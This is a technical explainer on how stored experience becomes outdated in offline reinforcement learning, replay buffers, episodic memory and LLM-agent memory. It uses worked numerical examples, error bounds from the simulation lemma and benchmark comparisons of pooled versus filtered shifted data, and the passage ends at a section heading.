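# Outdated and shifted data in agent memory and offline reinforcement learning

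## What agents store and how it becomes outdated

Agent memory is the stored experience that a decision-making program trains on or looks up when it chooses an action. The program may steer a robot, play a video game or book a flight as an assistant built on a large language model. Collecting new experience is slow and expensive, and in a hospital or on a road it can be dangerous, so designers let agents reuse what they or their predecessors recorded. Each stored item, whether a single step, a whole episode or a written fact, is a record. Most records are true when stored, but some become misleading after the environment or the agent changes. An outdated record is one that was true when stored but misdescribes the current environment, meaning the one in which the agent must now act.

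Most of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. It models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given these, earlier states and actions don't affect the probabilities. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k.

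*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the Intern Health Study, which follows newly qualified doctors in the United States. A phone app can send an intern a message encouraging her to sit less. The state consists of her mood score, step count and minutes of sleep. The action is whether to send a message, and the reward is the number of steps she walks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a thousand steps walked seven decisions from now count as about 478 steps today.

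A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the stored data. A Q-value is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking an action in a state and then following some policy. The optimal Q-function gives these values for the best policy, so an agent that knew it could simply pick the action with the highest number. Writing Q for the optimal Q-function, r for the reward function and T for the dynamics, with s′ and a′ for the next state and action, it satisfies

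Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states.

### Four stores, and how each one reaches a decision

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent's store is a dataset that was collected once and that the agent cannot add to. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a set of transitions, each holding a state, an action, a reward and a next state. In their health-care example, nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already hold long treatment histories it could learn from. A standard way to learn from such data is fitted Q-iteration, which starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere. For every transition, the algorithm computes a target, which is the stored reward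 plus the discounted value of the best action in the stored next state. Setting a Q-value to this target is called a Bellman backup. The algorithm then fits a new Q-function to all the targets by regression, and repeats. After training, the agent acts on the fitted Q-function and no longer uses the dataset. A record therefore affects decisions only through the Q-function it helped to fit, and deleting it changes nothing until somebody retrains the agent.

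A replay buffer also supplies training data, but it keeps filling while the agent acts. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design as a circular buffer, often holding one million transitions, in which each new transition replaces the oldest once the buffer is full. The learner trains on random batches from this buffer. In the classic Atari set-up, the learner updates its network once every four steps of play, so the network is updated 250,000 times between a transition's recording and its removal from a full buffer. The buffer therefore holds transitions collected by many successive policies. Outdated transitions are removed automatically, after a delay set by the buffer's size.

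Replay has recently returned in language model training. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) applies it to GRPO, a method in which the model writes several responses to one prompt and learns from how each response's reward compares with the others in its group. Writing new responses takes the most resources, especially when the model has to run searches along the way. Park and Chang therefore store whole groups, along with the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) when it wrote them, and mix some of these groups into later training batches.

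An agent can use an episodic memory without any training between storage and use. In *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016), the agent turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and keeps a table for each action that pairs embeddings with returns. A return is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, up to the end of the episode. When the agent meets a situation it has never seen, it estimates each action's return by averaging the returns of the k stored situations with the closest embeddings (k was 11 in the Atari experiments), then takes the action with the highest average. The embedding and the distance together form the similarity measure, which determines which stored situations count as similar to the current one. If the same state and action come up again, the table keeps the higher of the old and new returns, so the stored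 value can never fall. Blundell and colleagues give this as a reason why the rule does not suit environments with much randomness. The rule also suits declining rewards poorly, because a high return from before the decline stays until the table runs out of room and drops the entry for lack of use.

*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) changed two parts of this approach. Its stored values move toward each new estimate, so they can fall as well as rise. Its embeddings come from a neural network that keeps training during play, which lets the agent learn which details of a screen are relevant to reward. However, this means that old entries were written by a slightly different version of the network from the one now used to search for them.

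The memory of a language-model agent consists of text. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the agent's action as

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ),

where xₜ is the present input, Mₜ the memory, R the operation that reads from it and gₜ the agent's current goals. After acting, the agent updates the memory with what it did and what came back. The retrieved text simply joins the prompt, so one sentence can steer the very next action, and deleting that sentence takes effect at once. The texts vary a great deal. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) gives as an example of an episode a note that the previous plan failed because of missing API keys, the passwords that let one program call another. Du's example of a fact is "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which an agent might distil from three occasions on which the user corrected a date. According to *Don't Just Trust Your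 Memory* (2026), agents also keep verbal feedback, executable skills, guidelines and whole workflows.

Du reports a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with an active memory completed over 80 per cent of the tasks, compared with roughly 45 per cent for agents that had only a long prompt. Du also warns that inaccurate or outdated recall can do more harm than no recall, and that an agent's memories influence its actions, which it then records as new memories.

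### Five kinds of change

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) traces each part of a stored transition to its origin. The state comes from the distribution of states that the behaviour policy visits. The behaviour policy picks the action, the dynamics produce the next state, and the reward function assigns the reward. Each of these can change separately. If an agent searches its memory by similarity, the encoding used for the search can change too.

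All five could happen in the intern study. A new cohort might sleep less than the last one, which changes the states that occur. The organisers might decide to send fewer messages, which changes the behaviour policy. Interns who have had many messages may stop responding to them or come to resent them, so the same message in the same state leads to fewer steps. A new shift rota might alter how a bad night affects the next day's mood, which changes the dynamics. The engineers might replace the program that turns an intern's history into an embedding, which changes the embeddings even if the interns stay the same.

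The remedies in the table below include importance weights and pessimism. An importance weight is a record's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Multiplying by this weight makes rare but relevant records count for more. Pessimism means avoiding actions that the data barely cover, or lowering their value.

| What changes | What stays true in a record | What becomes false | Remedy that fits |
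|---|---|---|---|
| Which states occur | State, action, reward and next state | Nothing in the record itself; the mix of states in the store no longer matches the present mix | Importance weights; new data from states that have become common |
| Behaviour policy | State, action, reward and next state | Nothing in a single step; totals over many steps reflect the older choices | Importance weights; pessimism about rarely tried actions |
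| Rewards | State, action and next state | The reward, and any return or Q-value that includes it | Recompute the reward if the designers know the new rule; otherwise discount or retire the record |
| Dynamics | State and action; also the reward, if it depends on these alone | The next state as a guide to what now follows, and any return or Q-value that rests on it | Filter or correct transitions that have become improbable; drop data from before the change |
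| Encoding | Everything the record reports about the event | The stored embedding, and with it the record's distance from the present situation | Encode the original observations again |

"False" here means false as a description of the current environment. It remains true that the intern walked 9,000 steps that day, even if the environment changes later.

The rows fit single transitions best. A return in an episodic memory adds up rewards over a whole episode, so it depends on every action that followed. If the agent has since improved, the return is still correct for the older policy but underestimates what the agent could earn now. Text fits the rows even less well, because one sentence may hold several parts of a transition. For example, if a software update moves the Export button, the middle of the note "opened the File menu, clicked Export, got a PDF, user was happy" becomes useless,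 but the user still likes PDFs.

### Which changes alter the best action

In the 2022 version of their paper, Li and colleagues divide the first four rows by whether they appear in the Q-function. The dynamics and the reward function do, while the distribution of states and the behaviour policy do not. The equation for Q given earlier shows this, since it is built from r, T and γ and takes a state and an action as inputs. How often anybody visited that state, or tried that action there, does not affect what would happen if someone did.

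A made-up case with a single state and γ = 0.9 shows the difference. Suppose an intern walks 9,000 steps on a day with a message and 8,000 on a day without. The best policy is to send a message every day, which is worth 9,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 90,000. Skipping one message and then resuming is worth 8,000 + 0.9 × 90,000 = 89,000. These values are the same whether the study sent messages on half of all days or on a tenth of them. If the intern then tires of the messages and walks only 7,500 steps on days with one, the best policy is never to send, which is worth 8,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 80,000. Sending once and then stopping is worth 7,500 + 0.9 × 80,000 = 79,500. The old records of 9,000-step days now make sending look like the better action when it is the worse one.

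Changes in rewards or dynamics do not always alter the optimal Q-function. For finite sets of states and actions and bounded rewards, Li and colleagues prove that constant rewards and dynamics imply a constant Q-function for every stationary policy (one whose rule does not vary over time), which implies a constant optimal Q-function, which in turn implies a constant optimal policy. The reverse implications do not hold. If two next states are worth exactly the same, the dynamics can shift probability from one to the other without changing any Q-value. If every reward doubles, every Q-value doubles too, but the best action stays the same. Some outdated records are therefore harmless, at least for choosing actions. This is partly why Li and colleagues built a statistical test for changes in the optimal Q-function itself, and why they call testing the behaviour policy for changes "meaningless"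 for that purpose.

The first two changes leave the right answer the same but affect how well one can estimate it. With 1,000 daily records, a study that sends messages half the time has about 500 days on which to judge a message's effect. One that sends messages on a tenth of days has about 100, which makes the standard error of the average about 2.2 times as large. One that never sends messages has none, and collecting more data under the same policy won't change that. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the behaviour policy covers the actions the optimal policy would take, which they expect to hold in studies like the interns'.

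A change in how often each state occurs is harder to notice. Fitted Q-iteration minimises the squared error summed over all records, so a function too simple to fit every state will best fit the states that are most common in the records. If those states have since become rare, the function is most accurate on states the agent now seldom meets. Levine and colleagues treat this mismatch between the distribution a model trains on and the one it must work on as the fundamental difficulty of offline learning.

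The argument does not apply when only the encoding changes. The environment and the right action stay the same, but the agent may retrieve the wrong records when working out that action.

### Age and validity

A record is valid if it still describes the current environment. Its age, the time since the agent stored it, is not a reliable measure of validity. A person's birthplace is still correct ten years after an assistant records it, but their location may be wrong the next day. Even a new record may be wrong from the start if the agent took it from an old manual.

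The type of memory also doesn't determine whether it will become outdated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates episodes, which are tied to a time and a context, from general facts, which it treats as true regardless of when or where they were learned. This works for physical facts, such as water boiling at 100°C at sea level. It works less well for much of what assistants store as facts, such as a preferred date format or a home address, which hold only until the user changes them. Rules that delete every record older than a set number of days are, in Du's words, "blind to context". They can delete a user's birthplace, which is still correct, and keep yesterday's location, which may already be outdated.

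In the intern example, a record's age is a poor guide to whether it is outdated. Interns lose interest as they receive more messages, largely regardless of the date. A three-year-old record from one intern's first week may describe a newcomer's first week quite well, while last week's record from an intern who has received a hundred messages does not. If the state had included the number of messages received so far, this loss of interest would not have counted as a change in rewards. The date can always be added to the state too, which Li and colleagues mention as a way to extend proofs to changing environments, but this does little to make old data reusable because dates don't repeat.

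Age is a somewhat better guide to how much the policy has changed than to whether the world has. Fedus and colleagues measure a transition's age by the number of training updates since the agent recorded it, and treat this as a loose proxy for the difference between the old policy and the current one. They note that the proxy fails if the agent cycles through a small set of policies. Park and Chang measured the difference directly. For each token in a stored group, they compared the log-probability under the current model with that under the model that wrote it. They then averaged the squared differences over the group and reused the group only if the average was below a threshold. In their mathematics run, the pass rate fell sharply with age, but the ages of accepted and rejected groups overlapped considerably, and the check rejected some of the very newest groups. The problems and their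 answers stayed the same throughout, so the experiment covers only policy change and does not support using age to test whether the world has changed.

Relevance doesn't show whether a memory is still valid either. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to track the validity of an agent's memories, notes that a memory can remain highly relevant, and so keep being retrieved, after it has stopped being valid. For example, an agent that searches by similarity will find the user's old address an excellent match when asked where the user lives. Deleting the old address would also cause problems, because it is still the right answer when someone asks where the user lived last year. The agent can instead supersede the record, which means marking it as replaced by a newer one while keeping it as history.

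## How outdated records distort learned values

An agent that learns values from stored transitions uses each transition's reward and next state in a Bellman backup without checking whether they are still accurate. The resulting value then enters the backups of every state that leads to the updated one, so an outdated record can cause bad decisions even in states whose own records are all correct.

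### A junction and the state before it

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where it can take a shortcut or the road. The road always gives a reward of 7. The shortcut gives 10 if the robot gets through and 0 if it doesn't. The robot used to get through 90 per cent of the time, but since a flood damaged the shortcut, it gets through only 40 per cent of the time. The shortcut's expected reward has fallen from 9 to 4, so the robot should now take the road. The robot's stored data include 900 attempts at the shortcut from before the flood and 100 from after it, with success rates of exactly 90 and 40 per cent.

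In the first round of fitted Q-iteration, the target for each attempt is just its reward, 10 or 0. The number that minimizes the squared error over these targets is their average, (810 + 40) × 10 / 1,000 = 8.5. That is more than 7, so the robot takes the shortcut.

Each recorded success adds 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 to the estimate. At the present success rate, the 900 old attempts would include 360 successes instead of 810. The store therefore has 450 too many, which accounts for the whole gap between 8.5 and 4 (450 × 0.01 = 4.5). The old successes are wrong only in their proportion, and nobody could pick out the extra 450 because the shortcut still succeeds sometimes.

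New records correct the estimate slowly. With n of them, the pooled estimate falls below 7 when

(8,100 + 4n) / (900 + n) < 7, which means n > 600.

A robot that retrains as it works would have to take the shortcut about 500 more times, losing an average of 3 per trip, before it switched to the road. An offline agent collects no new records, so it never switches. Stored values never fall in the episodic memory of Blundell and colleagues, so the shortcut's value would stay at 10.

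One step before the junction is a depot with two exits. The first leads to the junction and gives no immediate reward. The second ends the trip with a reward of 7. Every record from the depot is correct, and the discount factor is 0.9. After the first round of training, the exits have values of 0 and 7, so the robot would choose correctly. In the second round, the junction's inflated value of 8.5 raises the first exit's target to 0 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, so the robot now chooses the junction. The true value of going there is at most 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and only if the robot then takes the road. It will take the shortcut instead, which lowers the value to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

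The error in the values shrinks as it passes back to earlier steps. It is 4.5 for the shortcut, 1.5 for the junction (8.5 instead of 7, since the road is always available) and 1.35 for the exit that leads to the junction. The loss in reward, however, grows from 3 at the junction to 3.4 at the depot. The depot's records are correct, so checking them would not reveal the fault.

Outdated failures can instead make the robot avoid an option that has improved. If the shortcut's success rate had risen from 40 to 90 per cent, the same mixture of records would give it a learned value of 4.5, when its true value is 9. The robot would take the road and earn, on average, 2 less per trip than it would by the shortcut. Even a robot that retrains as it works might never correct this error, because the low estimate would give it no reason to try the shortcut again.

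### How large the error can become

The robot passes the junction once per trip, but in a task that goes on indefinitely, an agent may meet changed dynamics at every step, and the errors add up. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the total error. Lobel and Parr write in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) that the lemma first appeared in work on exploration, where an agent plans with an imperfect model of its environment. It also applies to pooled records, because an agent that trains on them learns the values of a blended environment, whose rewards and dynamics are the averages in the pool.

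The lemma compares a policy's value in the blended environment with its value in the current one. Let e_r be the largest difference in expected reward between the two environments for any state and action. Let e_p be the largest total-variation distance between their next-state probabilities, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The shortcut has two next states, success and failure. Its success rate is 0.85 in the pooled data and 0.4 now, so the distance is 0.45. If rewards lie between 0 and R, every value lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ).

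Write V̂, r̂ and T̂ for the values, rewards and dynamics in the blended environment, and V, r and T for those in the current one. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other, for a policy that takes action a in state s, gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = [r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)] + γ · Σₛ′ [T̂(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′) + γ · Σₛ′ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [V̂(s′) − V(s′)].

The first part is at most e_r. The second comes from probability that goes to the wrong next states. At worst, a share e_p of it moves from the most valuable state to a worthless one, which changes the average by e_p · R/(1 − γ). The last part is an average of the errors at the next states, so it cannot exceed γ times the largest error anywhere. Calling that largest error D,

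D ≤ e_r + γ · e_p · R/(1 − γ) + γ · D.

Moving γ · D to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

value error ≤ e_r/(1 − γ) + γ · e_p · R/(1 − γ)².

The dynamics term has the extra 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong reward affects only one step's reward, while a wrong next state can deprive the agent of every reward that would have followed. Some papers write this term differently. Lobel and Parr, like *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), measure the dynamics error as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation, so their term has an extra 2 in the denominator. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows rewards as low as −R, which doubles the range of values and therefore the term.

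With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the reward term is 1 and the dynamics term is 99. Their sum is 100, which is also the highest value any state can have, so the lemma doesn't narrow the range of possible value errors in this case.

Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion, which allows another e_p of the probability to be misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead tracked the overlap between the two distributions of states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e_p of the overlap, so at least (1 − e_p)ᵗ remains after t steps, which never falls below zero. Their tighter bound is about 50 in the example above.

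Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches their bound, so no general bound can be lower. Suppose the old records come from a machine that always kept running and earned 1 per step. It now earns 0.99 per step and has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently at each step. Its value was 100 and is now just under 50. An error of one percentage point in the dynamics can therefore double a value estimate if the rare event is permanent and the agent plans far ahead.

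The lemma holds for any one policy, but an agent chooses the policy that looks best in the blended environment. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's true value is below the best policy's by at most twice the bound. The chosen policy looks at least as good as the best one, so any loss must come from overrating the chosen policy, underrating the best one, or both. At the junction, the robot values the road correctly but overrates the shortcut by 4.5, so it takes the shortcut and gets 3 less than it would have on the road.

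The damage is usually far smaller than the bound, because the lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, including ones the agent never encounters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the dynamics error over the states and actions the policy visits. If the error of 0.01 affected only 1 per cent of those visits, this version would bound the damage from the dynamics at about 2.

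The derivation also assumes that the lost probability moves from the best state to the worst. If the next states differ in value by at most 1, instead of by 100, the dynamics term falls from 99 to about 1. For example, a walking robot that lands a centimetre further along than it used to may be in an equally good position. Errors can also cancel, since an agent may overrate one step of a route and underrate the next. Even a large error does no harm if the best action still has the highest estimated value.

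### What happened when researchers pooled shifted data

Studies of offline reinforcement learning under changed dynamics usually train a simulated robot on about a million transitions from a standard simulator and a much smaller set, often 5,000, from an altered one. The standard simulator represents the environment before the change. The altered one has different gravity, friction, body part size or joint range, and researchers test the robot there. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert, though a good policy can exceed 100.

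The usual baseline mixes all the data and trains with implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL learns values from the stored actions alone, then trains a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to those that turned out better than average. *DARA* (2022) reported that standard offline methods failed to adapt when trained on such mixtures, and attributed the failure to the change in dynamics.

The closest available comparison between pooling old and new data and training on new data alone is in *RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026). They reran IQL on eight tasks, once with only new data and once with half of each training batch drawn from the old data, and kept the better result for each task. These scores add up to 359.5, compared with 232.4 for the published pooled IQL scores on the same tasks. Hopper, a one-legged robot, accounts for much of the gap. Under halved gravity, its score was 11.2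 in the published pooled runs and 52.7 in the rerun. However, choosing the better result by test score favors the rerun, which may also differ from the published runs in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show how often new data alone was better.

Other studies keep the same pool of data but change how much each old transition counts. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Long, 2026) tests a method that gives less weight to old transitions with misleading Bellman targets. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose joints had been changed, plain pooling scored 12.3 and this method scored 41.7. On Ant, a four-legged robot with an altered body, the difference was small, at 38.7 against 40.9.

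False values explain only part of the HalfCheetah result. Liu and Long's method uses old transitions only to learn Q-values and trains the policy on new ones. When they kept the weights but also let the policy imitate old actions, the average score dropped to 9.3, no better than plain pooling. An action that suited the old body can be wrong for the new one, and a policy that copies it will fail even with corrected values.

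In *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Yang and Xu (2026) varied how much the dynamics changed. For Walker2d, a two-legged walker, training on pooled data scored 67.9 with friction halved and 72.9 with friction doubled, but 5.7 at a tenth of the original friction and 5.4 at five times the original. Over all 32 combinations of robot, gravity and friction, pooling totalled 894.8, compared with 1,207.1 for their own method, which filters the old data.

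Xia and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the old records while the robot's environment stayed the same. They divided the old data into regions and added a different amount of random noise to the recorded states in each. With five levels of noise, Hopper scored between 6.9 and 12.0 when trained on the unfiltered mixture and between 35.0 and 40.3 with their filter. The environment and the clean records were the same for both, so the difference comes from how each method handled the noisy records. Noise is a cruder fault than a real change in dynamics, though, because it makes records wrong at random instead of consistently wrong in one direction.

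The table gives one unfavourable and one more favourable case for pooling from each study.

| Robot and change | Plain pooling | Alternative | What the alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity halved | 11.2 | 52.7 | Better of new data alone and half-old batches (Won and colleagues) |
| HalfCheetah, altered body | 24.5 | 22.8 | The same |
| HalfCheetah, altered joints | 12.3 | 41.7 | Weighted old data (Liu and Long) |
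| Ant, altered body | 38.7 | 40.9 | The same |
| Walker2d, friction × 5 | 5.4 | 15.9 | Filtered old data (Xia and colleagues) |
| Walker2d, friction × 2 | 72.9 | 62.0 | The same |
| Hopper, restricted joints, medium and expert data | 12.5 | 70.2 | Filtered old data (Qiao and colleagues) |
| Ant, restricted joints, expert data | 111.0 | 107.9 | The same |

Plain pooling is a strong baseline. On Walker2d with doubled friction, it beat all six of the specialised methods that Xia and colleagues tested. On Liu and Long's tasks with a simulated hand, it had a higher total score than four of the six earlier methods they compared. In most of these comparisons, however, the alternative also used old data, so the results show that a filter can discard or discount too much, but not whether the robot would have done better without the old data. In the one favourable case from Won and colleagues, HalfCheetah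 with an altered body, the difference was 1.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

### Why pooling sometimes helps

The size of the physical change is a poor predictor of how well an agent learns. Agents trained on pooled data scored 10.5 on Ant when gravity was halved and 31.5 when it was five times as strong. *ODRL* (2024), the benchmark that supplies many of these tasks, also reports that a larger gap in dynamics doesn't necessarily make learning harder.

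An old transition can closely resemble a new one and still distort learned values, because the error in the Bellman backup is the difference in reward plus the discounted difference in value between the old and new next states. In Liu and Long's illustration, two robots lift a leg to the same height and angle, but the one with the light upper body lands its jump while the one with the heavy upper body falls over. The transitions look almost identical but lead to very different returns. To check this, Liu and Long ran 10,000 old state-action pairs once each in the altered simulator and compared the resulting Bellman targets with the old ones. On one Walker2d task, the transitions ranked least similar by a standard distance score had smaller errors than those ranked most similar.

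It matters just as much whether the new data could have settled the decision alone. In the original junction example, the 100 new attempts put the shortcut at 4 with a standard error of about 0.5. That is enough to show that the road is better, so adding the old records only does harm. Suppose instead that the success rate had fallen to 75 per cent and the robot had only five new attempts. The shortcut would then be worth 7.5 and still be the right choice. Using the new attempts alone, the robot would wrongly choose the road whenever three or fewer succeeded, which happens about 37 per cent of the time. With the 900 old attempts included, its estimate would always be above 8.9, which is too high but leads to the right choice every time.

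With only 5,000 new transitions, many of a robot's possible states have no new record, and for those states an imperfect old record may be better than none. Where old and new records overlap, however, the old ones dominate. A learner that samples evenly from a pool of a million old and 5,000 new transitions draws 200 old ones for every new one. At that ratio, the damaged shortcut would have a pooled value of 8.98, close to its value before the flood.

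This imbalance may also explain why, in Liu and Long's experiments on HalfCheetah with an altered body, replacing the 5,000 new transitions from a mediocre policy with 5,000 from an expert lowered the pooled score from 30.0 to 8.5. An expert visits a narrow range of states, so only the old records cover what happens when the robot strays outside that range. When the old data was weighted, the same replacement raised the score from 44.0 to 59.6.

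Old records can also be useful because an expert made them. Qiao and colleagues gave a Hopper robot a small set of mediocre data from its own environment and a million further transitions, half from random behaviour in the same environment and half from an expert with a larger head. A filter based only on whether the dynamics matched kept just the random transitions, which described the robot's own body correctly but contained little worth imitating, and the robot scored 39. A filter that also measured how good the actions were kept some of the expert's transitions, and the robot scored 67.

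## How similarity measures become outdated

The robots in the previous section trained on all their records together, whereas an agent with an episodic memory bases each decision on only the few records that its similarity measure selects. An outdated record can therefore mislead the agent only in situations that the measure rates as similar to the recorded one. However, the measure can also become outdated, and it may then select records of the wrong situations even if every stored record is still correct.

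### Why a stored maximum cannot fall

At the end of each episode, the episodic controller built by Blundell and colleagues works back through its steps and updates its table of returns by the rule

Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), R},

where R is the return it has just received.

Suppose an action used to bring a return of 10 and now brings 2. Its entry stays at max{10, 2} = 10 no matter how many times the action returns 2. The agent will therefore keep choosing it over another action that reliably brings 5.

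Blundell and colleagues also tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, but this did worse in preliminary experiments. That makes sense for their games, which were deterministic and never changed. A low return after a high one usually meant the agent had played worse later in the episode, so the high one was better evidence of what the action could achieve. In a changing environment, a low return may mean the high one is no longer possible.

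The maximum matters only when a state repeats exactly, because in any other state the agent averages over neighbours. In the five Atari games, between about 10 and 60 per cent of state-action pairs had an exact match in the table, but in a set of three-dimensional mazes fewer than 0.1 per cent did. Where states never repeat, each low return gets its own entry, so the average over the neighbours can fall. For example, if each of 11 neighbours is either an old entry with a return of 10 or a new one with a return of 2, the estimate drops below 5 once seven of them are new.

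Even a full table may not drop the outdated 10, because an overrated action keeps drawing the agent back to its entry.

Pritzel and colleagues, whose stored values can fall, use the rule

Q ← Q + α · (new estimate − Q).

With a step size α of 0.5, two returns of 2 lower the stored value from 10 to 6 and then to 4, and the agent switches to the action worth 5. With α at 0.1, the switch takes ten returns. Each return is partly an estimate, because it sums the next 100 rewards and then adds the memory's stored value for the state the agent has reached, discounted by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If that stored value is 8 too high, the return is about 2.9 too high. Outdated values can therefore enter records that the agent writes after the change. Blundell and colleagues avoid this because their returns contain only rewards that the agent received.

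Le, George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, go further and move the values of several neighbouring entries towards each new return, with the closest moving most. They tracked the stored value of the starting state under a fixed policy in a version of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) with random noise in the rewards. Their averaged value settled near the true one, while the maximum stayed too high. The true value was constant, so the experiment doesn't test how well the rule handles change, only noise.

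They also ran a test in which the environment changed. An agent had to find its way through a small maze, shown as an image, and the walls moved at random before every episode. The controller with the maximum rule finished fewer episodes than an agent that moved at random. A deep Q-network also did worse than random movement, and it has no episodic table, so the maximum rule can't be the only cause. The memory that Le and colleagues designed did better than random movement. Its similarity measure compares everything the agent has done and seen so far in the episode, and this history can reveal which maze the agent is in. By contrast, a single image of a corner may match records from many mazes in which the same move led somewhere else.

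### How encoders drift away from their records

An encoder is a neural network that turns an observation into an embedding, and the embedding stored with a record is that record's key. A lookup works only if the encoder that embeds the current situation and the encoders that produced the keys give the same situation roughly the same embedding.

Imagine an encoder that turns each screen of a game into a single number. It puts a screen with treasure ahead at 1 and a screen with a trap ahead at 3, and the memory holds returns of 10 and 2 for walking forward from them. After further training, the encoder puts the treasure screen at 2.6 and the trap screen at 5. The next time the agent sees the treasure, its new embedding is 1.6 away from the old treasure key but only 0.4 away from the old trap key. Pritzel and colleagues weight each neighbour by

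1 / (squared distance + 0.001),

which gives the trap a weight of 6.2 and the treasure a weight of 0.39. The weighted average is about 2.5, so the agent may turn away from a treasure worth 10. The game hasn't changed and both returns are correct. If the agent ran both old screens through the new encoder, the treasure would match itself exactly and the estimate would return to 10.

Pritzel and colleagues describe their keys as slow-changing, but an entry can stay in the memory for a long time. Each action has room for 500,000 entries. An agent that uses six actions equally often needs three million steps to fill the memory, and training updates its encoder 750,000 times during those steps. Training also adjusts the stored keys a little, at a lower rate than it changes the values after a visit. The adjustments serve to reduce errors in the predicted value, so a stored key may still differ from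 the key the current encoder would produce for the same screen.

There is little direct evidence of how much this drift harms performance. Le and colleagues found that enlarging the memory past a certain point brought no benefit on a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They suggest that a large memory takes longer to replace old embeddings with more accurate ones. This explanation is plausible, but the result does not measure drift.

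An encoder that never changes cannot drift. Blundell and colleagues used two such encoders. One was a fixed random projection, which reduces the pixels to 64 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between images. The other was a network that they trained on a million frames of random play and then froze. The network did noticeably worse than the projection on the game Frostbite, and they suspect that random play never gets far enough into the game to supply useful training images. A frozen network may have the same trouble after the environment changes, because it has learned to distinguish only the situations that existed when it was trained.

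Pritzel and colleagues attribute their better scores partly to an encoder that learns from rewards, which can pick out the few pixels that matter. But such an encoder depends on the rewards staying the same. Suppose the colour of a door has never affected the reward, so the encoder has learned to ignore it. If only red doors now give a reward, red and blue doors will still have nearly identical embeddings, and the agent will average their returns together. Even entirely fresh records won't help until the encoder learns to tell the two colours apart.

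### Bisimulation distances

Bisimulation makes this dependence on rewards explicit by defining similarity through rewards and dynamics. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to next states that are themselves bisimilar. This is a strict requirement, since a tiny difference in one probability is enough to break it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ferns and colleagues (2004) with turning it into a distance. The distance d between states s and t satisfies

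d(s, t) = maxₐ { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(T(· | s, a), T(· | t, a)) }.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability mass must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Since d appears on both sides of the equation, one computes it much like Q-values, by starting from zero everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

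The distance limits how much the values of two states can differ. If V is a state's value under the best policy, then

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The inequality holds when all values and distances start at zero, and it still holds after each round of updates. Taking the same action in s and t gives rewards that differ by at most the first term. If the values of any two next states differ by no more than their distance, then moving probability from one set of next states to the other changes the average value by at most W. So if an agent borrows a record from a state at distance 0.5, the two states' true values differ by at most 0.5.

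That guarantee holds only in the environment for which the agent computed d. Consider two states that each lead back to themselves forever and give a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, both have a value of 10. Their rewards are equal, so the equation reduces to d = 0 + 0.9d, and the distance is 0. If one state's reward then drops to 0, the equation becomes d = 1 + 0.9d, and the true distance is 10, which equals the difference between the states' new values of 10 and 0. An agent that kept the old distance of 0 would treat records from the state that still gives rewards as perfect evidence about the other, and would expect 10 from a state whose value is now 0.

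Other changes make the records wrong even if the distance is correct, so a perfectly up-to-date measure can still select outdated records. If both states stop giving rewards, their distance is still 0, but every stored reward of 1 is outdated. If every reward in the environment doubles, all the distances double too, so each state keeps the same nearest neighbours, but their stored returns are half what they should be.

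### Why bisimulation struggled with offline data

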